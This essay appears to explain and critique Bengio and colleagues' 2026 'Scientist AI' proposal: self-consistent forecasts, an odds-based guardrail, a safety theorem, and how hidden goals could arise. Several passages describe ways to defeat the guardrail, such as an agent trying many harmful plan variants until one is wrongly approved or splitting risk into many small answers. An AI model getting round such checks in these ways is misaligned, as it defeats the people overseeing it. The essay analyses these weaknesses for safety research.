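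The forecast becomes less useful when publishing it changes the outcome. Suppose the bank is in worse trouble, and a run has a 60% chance if nobody reads the forecast. Publishing that figure would start a panic and raise the chance to 99%. If only the central bank reads the forecast and lends the bank enough money, the chance might fall to 5%. In both cases 60% is a poor guide to what will happen next, although it was a valuable warning to the central bank. It also does not help anyone decide whether to publish, because that depends on how readers will react. The assumption that nobody reads the forecast may also conflict with the data. If the system has overwhelming evidence that people always read its answers, it is reasoning about a nearly impossible situation, where its probabilities are least reliable.

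### Choosing between accurate forecasts

The 2026 proposal takes readers into account. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor estimate what would happen if a particular forecast were released, and treat the release as an outside intervention that has no effect on the predictor's training. A forecast $q$ is self-consistent if

$$q = Q(\text{run} \mid \text{somebody publishes } q)$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's estimate. In the first bank example, 10% and 99% both satisfy this equation. The choice between them belongs to the *scaffold*, the ordinary program that surrounds the predictor and decides what to release. The scaffold has to use explicit rules that people can audit. If the rule is to prefer the self-consistent forecast with the lower risk of harm, it publishes 10%.

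This keeps more of the forecast's usefulness, but the scaffold now chooses between futures, so someone has to specify which future is better. That is easy for a bank run but would be much harder for an election in which one self-consistent forecast helps the government and another helps the opposition. The scaffold could publish no forecast, but that might also help one side.

Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the central bank steps in whenever the forecast chance of a run is 50% or more, which reduces the actual chance to 10%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 90%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose the forecast that comes closest, which here is 50%, off by 40 percentage points. Telling the central bank the chance of a run with and without its help would be far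 more useful than any single number.

### The formal argument for safety

Bengio and colleagues confine their safety argument to the predictor. The scaffold may call other tools, including an agent, and may act on the results, so the whole system can be an agent even if the predictor isn't one. They do not claim to show that such a system is safe.

Their guardrail compares two probabilities of a harm that people have specified: $p_1$ if the scaffold releases an answer, and $p_0$ if it withholds the answer. It blocks the answer if

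$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. The fractions are odds, so the rule measures how many times greater the odds of harm become. If withholding the forecast leaves the chance of a bank run at 10%, publishing 99% gives a difference of about 6.8 and publishing 10% gives zero.

Measured this way, raising the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand scores 6.9, about the same as causing the bank run. Raising the chance of harm from 40% to 50% scores only 0.4. The rule is therefore much stricter about rare disasters than about harms that are already likely. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would be false if depositors took silence as bad news.

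Small risks can also add up. If 1,000 answers each increase the log-odds of a disaster by 0.009, a threshold of 0.01 per answer lets all of them through. Together they would multiply the odds by about 8,000, raising a one-in-a-million chance to almost 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a total risk budget for all the answers, but leave the details to future work.

The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount even behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their *loss*, a measure of how far their answers are from the correct probabilities. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group.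 Then, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If $C$ is a billion, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The proof takes only a few lines, but the strength of the guarantee depends on how small $C$ and $R$ are, and no one can calculate either directly.

The wider safety case also assumes that:

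- the labels on the training data reliably separate facts from claims
- the training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the correct probability
- nothing in training rewards a predictor for what its answers cause
- nobody has chosen the data or the starting probabilities to steer the result
- a predictor with the correct probabilities would itself stay within the risk limit when used with the guardrail

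The 2026 paper reports no experiments and presents no trained predictor. It specifies what the data labeling must achieve but does not give a finished method for doing it, and it leaves testing its main assumptions to later work.

### Whether a hidden goal could develop

A network trained only to predict might still develop a goal by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful goal would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each. If a predictor had a 1% chance of making each error, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be

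$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because the calculation treats the errors as independent. If one predictor in 100 had learned the false rule that flattering a vulnerable user is harmless, that single mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and the chance would be 1%. They answer that a shared misunderstanding of this kind would also have to be rare among predictors with the same loss, and that nothing in training would favor it. The first claim needs evidence, because networks tend to learn general rules, so their errors are often related. The second is persuasive as long as the misunderstanding doesn't help the predictor fit its data.

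Bengio and colleagues also define precisely when a predictor has no preference between futures. If the past and the starting probabilities give no reason to distinguish two futures, swapping them should leave the predictor's answers unchanged. In their example, a marker moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. Any published probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate.

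A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to position 10 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was left of 10 and 25% whenever it was right of 10. But left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a predictor without preferences must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it forecasts 75% at position 3, it must forecast 25% at position −3, which pushes the marker away from 10, so it can't steer the marker to 10 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to position 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition does not rule out every goal.

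Bengio and colleagues require this symmetry of the training process rather than the trained predictor, because an imperfect predictor will break it just by making uneven mistakes. They concede that outsiders would find the symmetry hard to verify from a system's behavior. To test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare, they describe training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

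A goal could also enter through a theory that explains the data well but contains hidden instructions to pursue some plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that such instructions make a theory longer and therefore less probable before any data is considered. However, any good theory of the world already has to describe people who have goals and make plans, so a theory with a hidden planner could reuse much of that description. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

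### Errors a guardrail inherits

A guardrail can approve a disastrous action without any deception, because it relies on the predictor's estimates, which may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues propose estimating how far off each probability might be and using the cautious end of the range. If the estimated risk is 3% but the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 12%, a guardrail with a 5% threshold should block the action.

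This works for errors in weighing known theories, but not for theories the system has not found. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. However many a person finds, there may be another somewhere they haven't been. If a guardrail at Knight Capital had not included the possibility that one server was still running the old code, it would have rated the new program as safe, with a narrow range of uncertainty. The 2026 safety argument does not cover such cases because it compares a predictor with the best conclusion from the available data, and those data may not reveal the relevant dangers.

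A guardrail's errors are more likely to matter if the agent searches for a plan that the guardrail will accept. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 200, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful variations will almost certainly get one through. OpenAI's sandbox had the same problem with thousands of agents. Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and that it could spend extra computing time on suspicious requests. The scaffold could also limit the number of attempts by stopping an agent after a few refusals.

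### Competition from agents and LawZero's funding

Customers may prefer systems that act because they are faster and cheaper, as Gwern argued. Bengio and colleagues answer that the scaffold can search databases, run code and use other tools while the predictor only makes predictions. A company could then sell a useful system whose goals are written in a program that people can read.

This answers part of the objection, but the design gives up one of the main advantages of agents, learning from the results of their own actions. Under this design, developers can add records of past results to the training data for a later predictor, but they cannot train the predictor through trial and error in the world, because that would bring back rewards for the effects of its answers. If trial and error turns out to be the best way to build systems that work for days on their own, companies that use it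 will have better products. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that only global coordination can solve this problem of competition, and that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer system already offers many of the same benefits.

Scientist AI still has to be built. In September 2026, Canada and Germany jointly awarded LawZero CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. A language model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals, so LawZero would have to train the predictor for the long-term design from scratch, which is likely to be expensive. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt an existing language model into a guardrail that estimates risks and briefly explains them. They also suggest training an existing model further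 with the new objective and the labeled data, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.
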